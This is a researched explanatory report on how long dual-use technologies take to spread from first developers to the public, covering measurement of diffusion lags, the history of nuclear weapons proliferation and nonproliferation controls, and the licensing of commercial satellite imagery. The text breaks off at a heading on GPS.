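# How long dual-use technologies take to spread from their first developers to the public: nuclear weapons, biotechnology, drugs, software and AI

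## What counts as the lag, and how the spread of a technology is measured

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. Nuclear reactions can generate electricity or destroy a city, and a program that finds flaws in a bank's computers is as useful to a thief as to the bank's engineers. Such technologies start with a frontier developer, meaning an organisation that has a given capability first or among the first, such as a government laboratory, a company or a university group. Some capabilities then stay with a handful of states for generations, while others reach the general public within months.

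The diffusion lag is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and a specified later stage of access to it. The stage must be specified because the length of the lag depends on whose access is being measured.

### Four stages of access

The electronic computer shows how far the answer moves with the stage chosen.

| Access stage | Who has the capability | The electronic computer | Years since first demonstration |
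|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | One frontier developer | Colossus, a British codebreaking machine, January 1944 | 0 |
| 2. Replication | Another expert group | ENIAC, in the United States, almost two years later | about 2 |
| 3. Sale or service to outsiders | Customers who can pay | Ferranti and Remington Rand deliver machines to customers, 1951 | 7 |
| 4. Ordinary use | People of ordinary means and training | Ready-assembled home computers go on sale, 1977 | 33 |

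The engineer Tommy Flowers drove Colossus to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944, according to the news site The Record. IEEE Spectrum's *UK Colossus Mark I First Started Cracking Wartime Codes 76 Years Ago* puts the gap between Colossus and ENIAC at almost two years. ENIAC's builders did not copy Colossus, which was secret, so replication here includes independent invention. The lag for the computer is two, seven or thirty-three years, depending on which stage is measured.

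Researchers disagree about end points even within one field. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found no consensus on when an energy technology counts as mature. Some analysts measure the time until a source supplies about 1% of the world's energy. Others measure how long it takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual level. Gross and colleagues suspect that this difference explains part of the disagreement over whether energy transitions are fast or slow.

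The dates in the computer example track a kind of product rather than a level of performance, since Colossus and a home machine of 1977 did different jobs. A stricter method is to specify one level of performance and find when each group could first reach it. The time this takes is different from the public's distance behind the moving frontier. If the best laboratory improves every year and the public always trails it by three years, every fixed capability reaches the public in three years, yet the public never has what the laboratory has today. It can therefore be true both that the technology has spread and that the leaders are still ahead. This distinction often complicates arguments about open-weight AI models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), since people describe them as so many months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through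 the developer's own service.

Being able to obtain a technology (availability) is also different from using it (adoption). A village within range of a 4G mast, for example, has 4G available even if nobody there owns a suitable phone.

A technology usually has to be widely adopted before it has economic effects. Electric motors took nearly two decades after their demonstration to reach 5% of US manufacturing and another two to reach 50%, according to Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011). Harmful use can require far less adoption. If, hypothetically, one person in 100,000 would use a tool to do serious harm, a million people with access would include about ten such people, even if the million were only 1% of the eventual market. The number of people with access is therefore often a better measure for misuse than the share of the economy, which is the relevant measure for productivity.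 This doesn't always hold, because the damage from an addictive drug grows with the number of people who take it, and some misuse requires money or skill that most people with access lack. Still, the date that matters for misuse usually comes early, before most adoption statistics begin.

### The S-shaped curve

Few people adopt a new product at first, then many do within a short span, and the remaining adopters follow slowly. Gross and colleagues review several explanations for this pattern. In the "epidemic" account, people adopt once they have learned enough about the product, so lack of information limits early adoption. In the "probit" account, firms find the product worthwhile at different times because their aims and skills differ. In the Bass model, which marketing researchers use, buyers are either innovators or imitators, and the chance of a first purchase rises linearly with the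 number of previous buyers.

The usual formula for the S-shape is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is adoption at time t, and L is the ceiling at which adoption levels off. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when adoption reaches half of L and stops accelerating. The steepness, k, sets how fast adoption grows. While adoption is low, it multiplies by about e^k each year. Adoption is a tenth of the ceiling when the exponential term equals 9, and nine tenths when it equals 1/9, so the time between those two points is ln 81 / k, or about 4.39 / k.

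In a hypothetical country of 10 million households, 80% will eventually own a product whose adoption curve has a midpoint in year 30 and a k of 0.16. Ownership is 0.7% in year 0, 3% in year 10, 13% in year 20, 40% in year 30 and 67% in year 40. It takes 27.5 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling, from about year 16 to about year 44. A market analyst would see little of interest before year 16, although about 65,000 households already own the product in year 0.

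The steepness, k, measures only how fast a technology spreads once adoption is under way. A technology can stay in a laboratory for thirty years and then spread quickly, which gives it a high k and a very long lag. How well the logistic curve fits also depends on what people count. *Technological progress at national level*, an analysis of 27 technology datasets, found the curve a robust description of adoption. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread logistically once the measure includes how heavily each adopter uses them, so that an office with ten telephones counts for more than an office with one.

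### From invention to arrival

The standard estimate of the whole delay, counted from invention, comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which found that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The paper's 2008 draft puts the average at 47 years and explains the method in detail. The data cover 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity, personal computers and MRI scanners, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

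The records give quantities, such as tonnage of ships or number of cars, and often begin well after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the arrival date from the bend in the growth curve. In their model, each new version of a technology adds a lot to a country's gains at first and less later. After allowing for the size and income of the economy, the logarithm of the quantity in use contains a steady trend plus a term proportional to ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the arrival year. That term is ten times as steep five years after arrival as it is fifty years after, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. They fitted the American series first, assumed that its trend and curvature parameters hold everywhere, and then solved for T in each other country. For steam and motor ships, whose lags are counted from an American patent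 of 1788, the estimated arrival dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The method is ingenious but noisy. For 394 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, it put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 pairs. Among these, the median lag was 35 years and the standard deviation was 39, so the famous average describes rather few cases. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, whereas personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began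 long before the digital economy.

Arrival in this sense is when a country starts using a technology, which falls somewhere between sale to outsiders and ordinary use. Most of the country's inhabitants may not use the technology until decades later.

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. For the telephone, which dates from 1876, the lag was 1 year at the 10th percentile of countries, 54 years at the median and 92 at the 90th percentile. Being recent was not enough for a technology to spread quickly in their results. They date both personal computers and electric cars to 1973, but the average lag was 14 years for computers and 37 for electric cars. For solar cells, which they date to 1954, it was 56 years.

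At the other extreme, 4G took 2 years. That figure calls for some caution, because it is counted from 4G's commercial launch in 2009, while the figure for solar power is counted from a cell in Bell Laboratories. The 4G data also count everyone within network coverage, whether or not they use it, while the electric-car data count vehicles. Part of the fall from 119 years for ships to 2 years for 4G therefore comes from a change in what the numbers measure. The newest entry in the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has the same problem. The report says generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but this measures the time from public release to first use, not to wide use.

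### What goes with fast adoption

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of Technology Diffusion Speed in Countries*, began with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies from the Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) dataset and fitted a logistic curve to each. The median steepness, k, was 0.16, the same as in the example above. Later technologies spread faster. The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, commercialised in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, commercialised in 2011.

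Products spread faster if they were small, cheap, simple and standardised, had short working lives, or used little material per dollar of value. Infrastructure had a median k of 0.08, equivalent to a climb of 55 years, and digital technologies 0.26, or 17 years. Contrary to expectation, products that replaced an existing one spread more slowly, and national spending on research and development showed no significant relationship with speed. Individuals seemed to adopt faster than firms, but firms were faster after controlling for the product's size and price.

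These are weak correlations. No combination of characteristics that Greene and colleagues tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so a description of a technology narrows the forecast only modestly. They also dropped series that fitted the logistic curve poorly and any with a k above 1 (a climb of less than 4.4 years), which they considered possibly implausible. This filter would have excluded any technology that spread through a country in months, the kind of case that matters most for very short lags.

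The date of a technology's introduction may have no effect of its own on how fast it spreads. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* examined 31 electrical products in American homes and found that the time taken to climb from 10% to 90% halved, from 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that did so in 1980. Purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the type of product explained almost all of the difference, and no trend remained after the study controlled for them. In HATCH, the year of commercialisation still had predictive power when Greene and colleagues held product size, material use and lifetime constant one at a time, but this is a weaker test because it leaves most other changes over the period uncontrolled.

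### Errors that recur in the data

Secrecy can hide the date a technology was first developed, which makes its lag look shorter than it was. According to IEEE Spectrum, the public did not generally know that Colossus existed until 1975, and until then most historians of computing credited ENIAC as the first electronic computer. Anyone who measured the computer's lag before 1975 therefore started counting almost two years late and missed a whole access stage, since two groups had already built such machines by the end of 1945 or soon after. Daniel Gross (2023) found that the US patent office imposed secrecy on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, and that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. Lags are likely to be most underestimated for military technologies, whose developers have the strongest reasons to hide them.

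Another error comes from studying only technologies that did spread. Gross and colleagues found that technologies took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread use, but all 13 of their cases were commercial successes. Greene and colleagues acknowledge the same bias in HATCH. A capability that never left its first developers has no completed lag, so it is left out of the average, which is then too short. For dual-use technologies, this excludes the cases in which cost, secrecy or law held a capability back.

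Recent technologies are harder to measure because they have not had time to show a long lag. If in every period a third of technologies took 10 years to spread, a third took 30 and a third took 50, a researcher in 2026 who counted only completed cases would find an average lag of 30 years for inventions of 1970, 20 years for those of 1990 and 10 years for those of 2010. Spread would appear to accelerate even though lags had not changed. *Tricked by Truncation* showed mathematically and by simulation that leaving out unfinished cases can also create false evidence that adopters influence one another. Of the four remedies it tested, only a corrected likelihood function protected against this.

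Including young technologies and fitting a curve to their first few years does not solve the problem either. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that, under conditions typical of marketing data, estimates of the Bass model can be 20% too low for the eventual number of adopters and 30% too high for the strength of imitation. A product that is still spreading can therefore seem to have almost finished, which makes its spread look faster than it is.

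This cannot explain all of the historical acceleration. Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same slope among inventions from before 1950, for which even a lag of half a century could have been observed. The evidence for the period after 1990 is much weaker. Fink and colleagues report that lags shrank by 5.7% with each later year of invention after 1990, compared with 0.9% before, but their post-1990 technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of a single product.

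## Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a capability that has never reached the public. The United States exploded the first one 81 years ago, and nine states have them today, fewer than one in twenty of the world's countries. No private group is known to have built one. Replication came four years after the first demonstration, but the weapon has not reached the later access stages. There is no known sale of a finished weapon and no sign that ordinary use is approaching.

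### Ten states in sixty-one years

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) counts a country as a nuclear power once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. The table uses the dates of first tests where possible, because they are certain, and estimates for Israel and South Africa, which have never acknowledged a test. Most of the starting dates used for the last column come from *Knowing Machines*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie.

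| State | First test or weapon | Years since the previous state | Years since its programme began |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Test, July 1945 | – | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Test, August 1949 | 4.1 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | Test, October 1952 | 3.1 | 5 |
| France | Test, February 1960 | 7.4 | 5 |
| China | Test, October 1964 | 4.7 | about 9 |
| Israel | Weapon, about 1967 | about 3 | about 10 |
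| India | Test, May 1974 | about 7 | about 10 |
| South Africa | Weapon, about 1979 | about 5 | about 8 |
| Pakistan | Test, May 1998 | about 19 | about 24 |
| North Korea | Test, October 2006 | 8.4 | start uncertain |

Some of these dates are debatable. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful and, according to Jo and Gartzke, who compiled a dataset of weapons programmes, made no weapons until the late 1980s. Pakistan probably had a usable weapon by then too, about a decade before its test. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them from 1989 and admitted to them only in 1993. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are not in the table because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

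A new nuclear state appeared every 6.8 years on average, but the pace slowed. The first five took 19 years and the next five took 42. No other state has acquired nuclear weapons in the twenty years since North Korea's first test.

The programmes also became longer, although each newcomer had more published information to read than the one before. Later entrants were mostly poorer, worked in secret and lacked the urgency of a world war, so the longer programmes don't show that the task became harder. But they do suggest that later entrants were not short of published information.

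### A bomb on paper

Knowledge of how to design a bomb spread much faster than bombs did. In 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of its wartime bomb project. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it failed, and the case drew far more attention to the article.

The most direct evidence comes from the Nth Country Experiment at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon for an imaginary country of limited means. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists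 could use open literature and the laboratory's computers but no classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that the members' facial expressions would not give anything away.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took three years part-time, or about three person-years, and ended with a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

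Nobody built the device, made fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) or detonated anything. The physicists assumed that their country would have the necessary factories and could produce plutonium, which they identified as the main expense. The plutonium facilities were estimated to cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The experiment therefore tested whether capable outsiders could produce a sound design, but not whether they could manufacture it.

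Three years is also an unreliable figure for the design alone. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But they also chose the harder of two basic approaches, partly because they found it more appealing, and two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

### Why the material is the bottleneck

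Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are almost identical chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Enrichment plants instead use their difference in mass, which is little more than 1%, and must repeat the process many times because each step achieves so little. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it in their fuel, and reprocessing plants extract it from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that people must handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding.

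Both routes require industrial plant and specialised equipment that must run for a long time. According to MacKenzie, 45,000 people worked on building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford at the peak of construction. The plutonium cost about a billion dollars at 1940s prices, so the weapon designers had little reason to economise on their own work.

Governments can control factories and equipment much more easily than knowledge. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members renounced nuclear weapons, accepted inspection of their nuclear material and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. After India's test in 1974, the main exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. These supply controls are a form of nonproliferation, the policy of keeping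 a capability from spreading to more actors. They work only as long as the equipment is hard for importing countries to make themselves.

### Centrifuges and the limits of supply controls

That condition may have stopped holding decades ago, according to *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium. He argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s model without foreign help or export-controlled materials. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect.

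The argument rests mainly on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's conclusion that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", and that many or most of today's developing countries could probably muster the same resources. In Kemp's account, the machines needed for a weapon had stayed the same while countries' own abilities grew, and access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News reports a further finding from the same research, that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Kemp therefore recommends addressing the reasons states want weapons.

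American officials were already worried about this in 1960, when they tried to persuade their West European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. A contractor's report from the period, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, concluded that a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult" to build. But the contractor thought a relatively underdeveloped country would need foreign help to build one quickly.

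That qualification is the best reply to Kemp. Controls can matter even if they stop nobody, because delay gives other governments time to find a programme and act against it. Kemp accepts that they still help in some cases, such as Libya and Iraq. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely agreed with Kemp but doubted that one article would settle a question that has divided American specialists since 1945. The evidence also does not fully support the broadest version of the claim, because making centrifuges is easier than running enough of them, reliably and for long enough, to supply a weapon. Kemp's history undermines the idea that export controls can prevent proliferation, but they may still delay it.

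### Espionage and the Khan network

Spies and illicit suppliers offered some states a shortcut. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet designers decided to copy it. Although Stalin gave the project the highest priority, they still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The designers' leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. It did let them concentrate on one route, whereas the Americans had pursued several at once. The number of years this saved is unknowable, but the Soviet Union clearly still had to build a nuclear industry.

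Pakistan took a shortcut to producing enriched uranium. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor of URENCO, a European enrichment company, and took knowledge of its centrifuges home. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis judges that this help had little effect on how quickly Pakistan developed its own bomb. American officials quoted by MacKenzie said Pakistan needed several years to master the proven design.

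Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons. This is the closest nuclear weapons have come to the third access stage, sale to outsiders. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without a weapon. Iran, which had more engineers and more time, developed a large enrichment programme from the designs it bought. The network thus shortened the lag for Iran but hardly at all for Libya.

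### Skill that documents do not convey

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) offers an explanation for these disappointing shortcuts. Tacit knowledge is skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice and contact with experts and that written instructions do not convey. If making a bomb depends on such skill, a country with a complete set of drawings still has to learn much of the work for itself. If all designers stopped working for two generations, the skill might disappear, and their successors would have to reinvent the weapon.

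MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how physicists expected bomb design to be the easy part of the Manhattan Project once the fissile material was available. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, who insisted that computer models could not replace judgement gained from experience. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which may have given them a motive to say this, but laboratory members who favoured a ban also acknowledged the role of judgement.

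The British bomb fits the argument well. Over twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote down what they remembered in a manual for copying the American weapon. The whole atomic research establishment was originally planned to have fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, excluding industrial workers. It took five years to produce a weapon, which differed from the American one. Iraq later bought much of its equipment abroad, but after some fifteen years it still had no weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. One reason was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled an unfinished reactor that may have been meant to supply plutonium for the weapon.

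Other parts of the record fit less well with the idea that local skill is decisive. If it were, newcomers should often have failed at their first attempt, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the first tests abroad all seemed to have succeeded. However, North Korea's first test, eleven years after their article, produced an explosion well below the announced size. Most later countries also got from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. By MacKenzie's dates, the United States took seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight.

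The most serious problem is that almost every programme had to produce its own fissile material while it designed a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the total time therefore does not show how long the design work alone would have taken. They also could not rule out that a group that somehow obtained the material could build a cruder weapon more quickly, and experts have disagreed about this for decades. The Nth Country Experiment does not settle the disagreement, because its participants never had to make anything.

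Dennis sensibly calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", which causes more early failures, higher costs and delay but will not stop a determined state. States can shorten the delay by hiring people who have the skill, as Iran reportedly did with a former Soviet weapons scientist. Some of the skill also becomes unnecessary when manufacturers build it into equipment that anyone can buy, which has happened much more in biology.

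### States that could build weapons and have not

Difficulty alone cannot explain the slow spread, because many countries have overcome the hardest part. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs, known as nuclear latency, between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them acquired arsenals. Japan, for example, has had enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades without building a weapon.

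Latency is a loose measure because the count is based on enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a country with such a plant may still be years from a usable weapon. Sagan criticised as misleading Greenpeace's claim that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within months. Still, even if half of the 21 unarmed countries were further from a bomb than the term "latent" implies, about as many states would have held back as built weapons.

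*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme. This list differs from the earlier one, and the matching totals are a coincidence. Fourteen of the countries stopped before launching a programme. Of the seventeen that launched one, ten obtained deliverable weapons and seven did not. Technical failure does not fully explain those seven cases either. A lost war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme, and Libya gave up its programme through negotiation.

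Alliances explain some of the restraint. A country under the protection of a nuclear power has less to gain from its own bomb, and might lose the protection by building one. In their introduction to a collection of studies on the subject, Gartzke and Kroenig report that one study found security guarantees reduced the incentive to develop independent nuclear capabilities.

The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to isolate, because states that did not want nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse to sign. France and China stayed out at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had active weapons programmes. An essay on the history site Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Iraq and Libya later pursued weapons while they were members, and North Korea left in 2003. But the treaty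 made inspections routine and gave governments legal grounds to object to suspicious programmes, so it probably strengthened restraint that had other causes.

Some of this restraint is provisional. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) lists hedging as one way states pursue the bomb. A hedging state develops the means to build a weapon but postpones the decision to build one. If it later decides to go ahead, most of the technical delay has already passed.

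In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade, eight states had tested or built a weapon. More states than Kennedy feared did eventually gain the technical capacity to build one, so the shortfall probably reflects political restraint more than inability. The two are hard to separate completely, because a weapon that is expensive and slow to develop is also less attractive. Terrorist groups, by contrast, have no alliances to lose and sign no treaties, and the most plausible reason that none has built a bomb is lack of access to fissile material.

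### The civilian branch

Nuclear reactors use the same physics as weapons, but governments promoted their spread. Scientists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, and by the end of the 1950s suppliers were selling power reactors abroad. The civilian technology had reached the third access stage in about 16 years. The world's nuclear generating capacity grew from 1 gigawatt in 1960 to 100 gigawatts by the end of the 1970s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Materials and Fuel Cycle Services*. About thirty countries now have nuclear power stations. Even with government promotion, cost and danger have kept reactors in the hands of states and large companies.

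Civilian nuclear cooperation also helped countries acquire some of the materials and skills needed for weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and South Africa's nuclear engineers gained experience from foreign cooperation on nuclear power. Another study in Gartzke and Kroenig's collection found that the IAEA's technical assistance made proliferation more likely. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Miller argues that such a programme increases technical capacity but also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

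## Satellite images and satellite navigation

A country that operates a satellite can share its pictures or signals without handing over the machine, as it would if it sold a reactor. The United States built reconnaissance satellites in secret in the 1960s and developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces in the 1970s. Anyone with a phone can now use GPS and see pictures about as sharp as those the early spy satellites took. In both cases the provider decided when to give the public access, and could still lower the quality of the service or withdraw it. Developers of closed AI models have similar control over access to their models.

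### One-metre pictures from 1963 to 2005

The resolution of a satellite picture is roughly the size of the smallest object a viewer can make out. A viewer can see large buildings at a resolution of 10 metres and cars at 2 metres, but can't see people even at 1 metre.

The first American reconnaissance satellite, Corona, began taking pictures in August 1960. Its resolution started at about 8 metres and eventually reached about 2, according to *Corona Facts*, published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. A second system, Gambit, covered less ground in more detail. *Looking Closer and Looking Broader* (McDonald and Widlake, 2012) reports that Gambit's second mission, launched on 6 September 1963, achieved a resolution of 2.5 feet (0.76 metres). The intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A “Rifle” in Space* (2003), puts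 Gambit's early resolution at about four feet (1.2 metres), improving to two feet (0.6 metres) before the last flight of that model in 1967. If Richelson is right, the table's lags for one-metre pictures are up to four years too long.

| Access stage | Resolution of 2 metres | Resolution of 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First demonstration | Gambit, September 1963 | Gambit, September 1963 |
| 2. Replication | Soviet satellites, during the 1960s | Date uncertain |
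| 3. Sale to outsiders | Russian images, August 1992 (29 years) | Ikonos images, January 2000 (36 years) |
| 4. Ordinary use | Microsoft TerraServer, 1998 (35 years) | Google Maps and Google Earth, 2005 (42 years) |

Fomtchenko and Movlyav (1996) write in *High Resolution Remote Sensing* that Soviet images with a resolution of 5 metres became available in 1987, and that the Russian government allowed the use of 2-metre images in international projects in August 1992. Both were directors of Sovinformsputnik, a Moscow company that sold the pictures, so they knew the trade well but had a product to promote. In February 1993, Russian and Belarusian officials were looking for customers at a conference in California, where their stand displayed a satellite picture of Washington and a sign saying that one could count the cars parked near the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Sale*.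 Pike (1997) recorded in *Space Information* that by 1997 a picture of a square two kilometres on each side cost $300.

Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging, was the first commercial satellite with a resolution of one metre. According to ESA's *IKONOS-2 Overview*, the company lost its first Ikonos at launch in April 1999, launched an identical one on 24 September and began selling pictures on 1 January 2000.

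For most places, free public viewing of satellite pictures is best dated to 2005, when Google added them to Google Maps and released Google Earth. Maxar's *Commemorating the Beginning of Commercial Satellite Imagery with the Launch of IKONOS* credits Ikonos pictures on these services with giving people their first view of their own homes from space. TerraServer, a Microsoft website, was already letting anyone browse Russian 2-metre pictures for free in 1998, with downloads starting at $7.95 (SpaceDaily, 1998), but those pictures covered only about 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the world's land.

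Both secrecy and technical limits caused the delay. Eastman Kodak built the cameras for both Gambit and Ikonos, and Lockheed worked on both satellites, so American industry already had the skill. But the early Gambit satellites could not have supported a business. They recorded on film, which they dropped in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in mid-air, and no flight lasted longer than eight days. Over four years, 38 launches returned about 19,000 frames. Ikonos sent its pictures down by radio, had a design life of seven years and produced almost 600,000 public images. A commercial service needed digital cameras and long-lived satellites as well as permission. It is hard to say how much of the 36-year delay each accounts for.

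A later Gambit model, which flew from 1966 to 1984, often achieved a resolution of about six inches (15 centimetres), according to Richelson. The public therefore got the government's 1963 capability in 2000, but the images available to it were still much less detailed than those the government had taken decades earlier.

### Licences and foreign competitors

Congress first gave the US Commerce Department the power to license private imaging satellites in 1984, and rewrote the rules in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. The act's licensing section, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, barred American companies from operating such satellites without a licence. The Secretary of Commerce had to decide on an application within 120 days or explain the delay to the company. Licence holders had to operate in a way that preserved national security, notify the government of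 planned agreements with foreign customers, and offer any country the raw images of its own territory. If a company broke the rules, the Secretary could ask a court to stop its operations immediately.

The act left open how sharp an image the government would let companies sell. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Commercial Imagery* (1993) records a hearing that November at which officials and companies argued about this. Michael Newlin of the State Department said that until that summer the government had simply refused companies' requests to sell reconnaissance technology abroad. R. James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, warned that images with one-metre resolution would reveal a great deal about an adversary's activities and, combined with accurate positioning data, could be used to aim weapons.

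The argument for opening the market was largely about foreign competition. France's SPOT satellite had been supplying 10-metre pictures since 1986, and a Russian organisation was marketing 2-metre pictures in the United States. James Baker, head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issued the licences, thought it unwise to impose limits on American companies that their foreign rivals did not face. He preferred to attach conditions to a licence rather than refuse it, except possibly for resolutions finer than one metre.

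President Clinton settled the matter in March 1994 with a directive, which the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994) reproduces along with the advice behind it. The government would normally approve applications if similar pictures were already on the world market or would be soon. In return, companies had to keep a year's record of what their satellites had photographed, use only government-approved encryption, and send data in a format the government could read in a crisis. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop photographing an area or distributing the pictures when national security or foreign policy required it, a power that became known as shutter control.

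Clinton's adviser Samuel Berger, in recommending the directive, wrote that the American lead was eroding. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and Israel, India, South Africa, Canada and South Korea were developing the capability. Berger added that the spread of the technology had left fewer intelligence methods worth protecting, which made it harder to justify refusing exports.

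Foreign competition explains why the United States opened the market, but only partly explains why it licensed one-metre satellites. SPOT's pictures were ten times coarser than those Ikonos would sell, and even the Russian ones were twice as coarse. Baker told the senators that American companies should be able to offer better pictures than foreign ones. The contractors also badly needed new customers. One industry survey found that half the jobs in their field had disappeared since the late 1980s.

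The government then relaxed the limits in steps. By 2011, according to McDonald and Widlake, NOAA's licences allowed black-and-white pictures with a resolution of 0.5 metres and colour pictures with a resolution of 2 metres. In 2014 the government lowered these limits to 0.25 metres and 1 metre, after a request from the American company DigitalGlobe, which launched a satellite with a resolution of 0.31 metres that August. The earlier limit had restricted what companies could sell, but their satellites could take sharper pictures. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, took pictures at 0.41 metres, which the US government could have at full sharpness, while other customers received versions coarsened to 0.5 metres.

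The Satellite Industry Association (2022) still argued that American firms would keep losing business to foreign competitors unless the reviews became more efficient. The association represents those firms, but national licensing does have a real weakness, since limits on American satellites do not bind foreign sellers.

### The deliberate error in GPS

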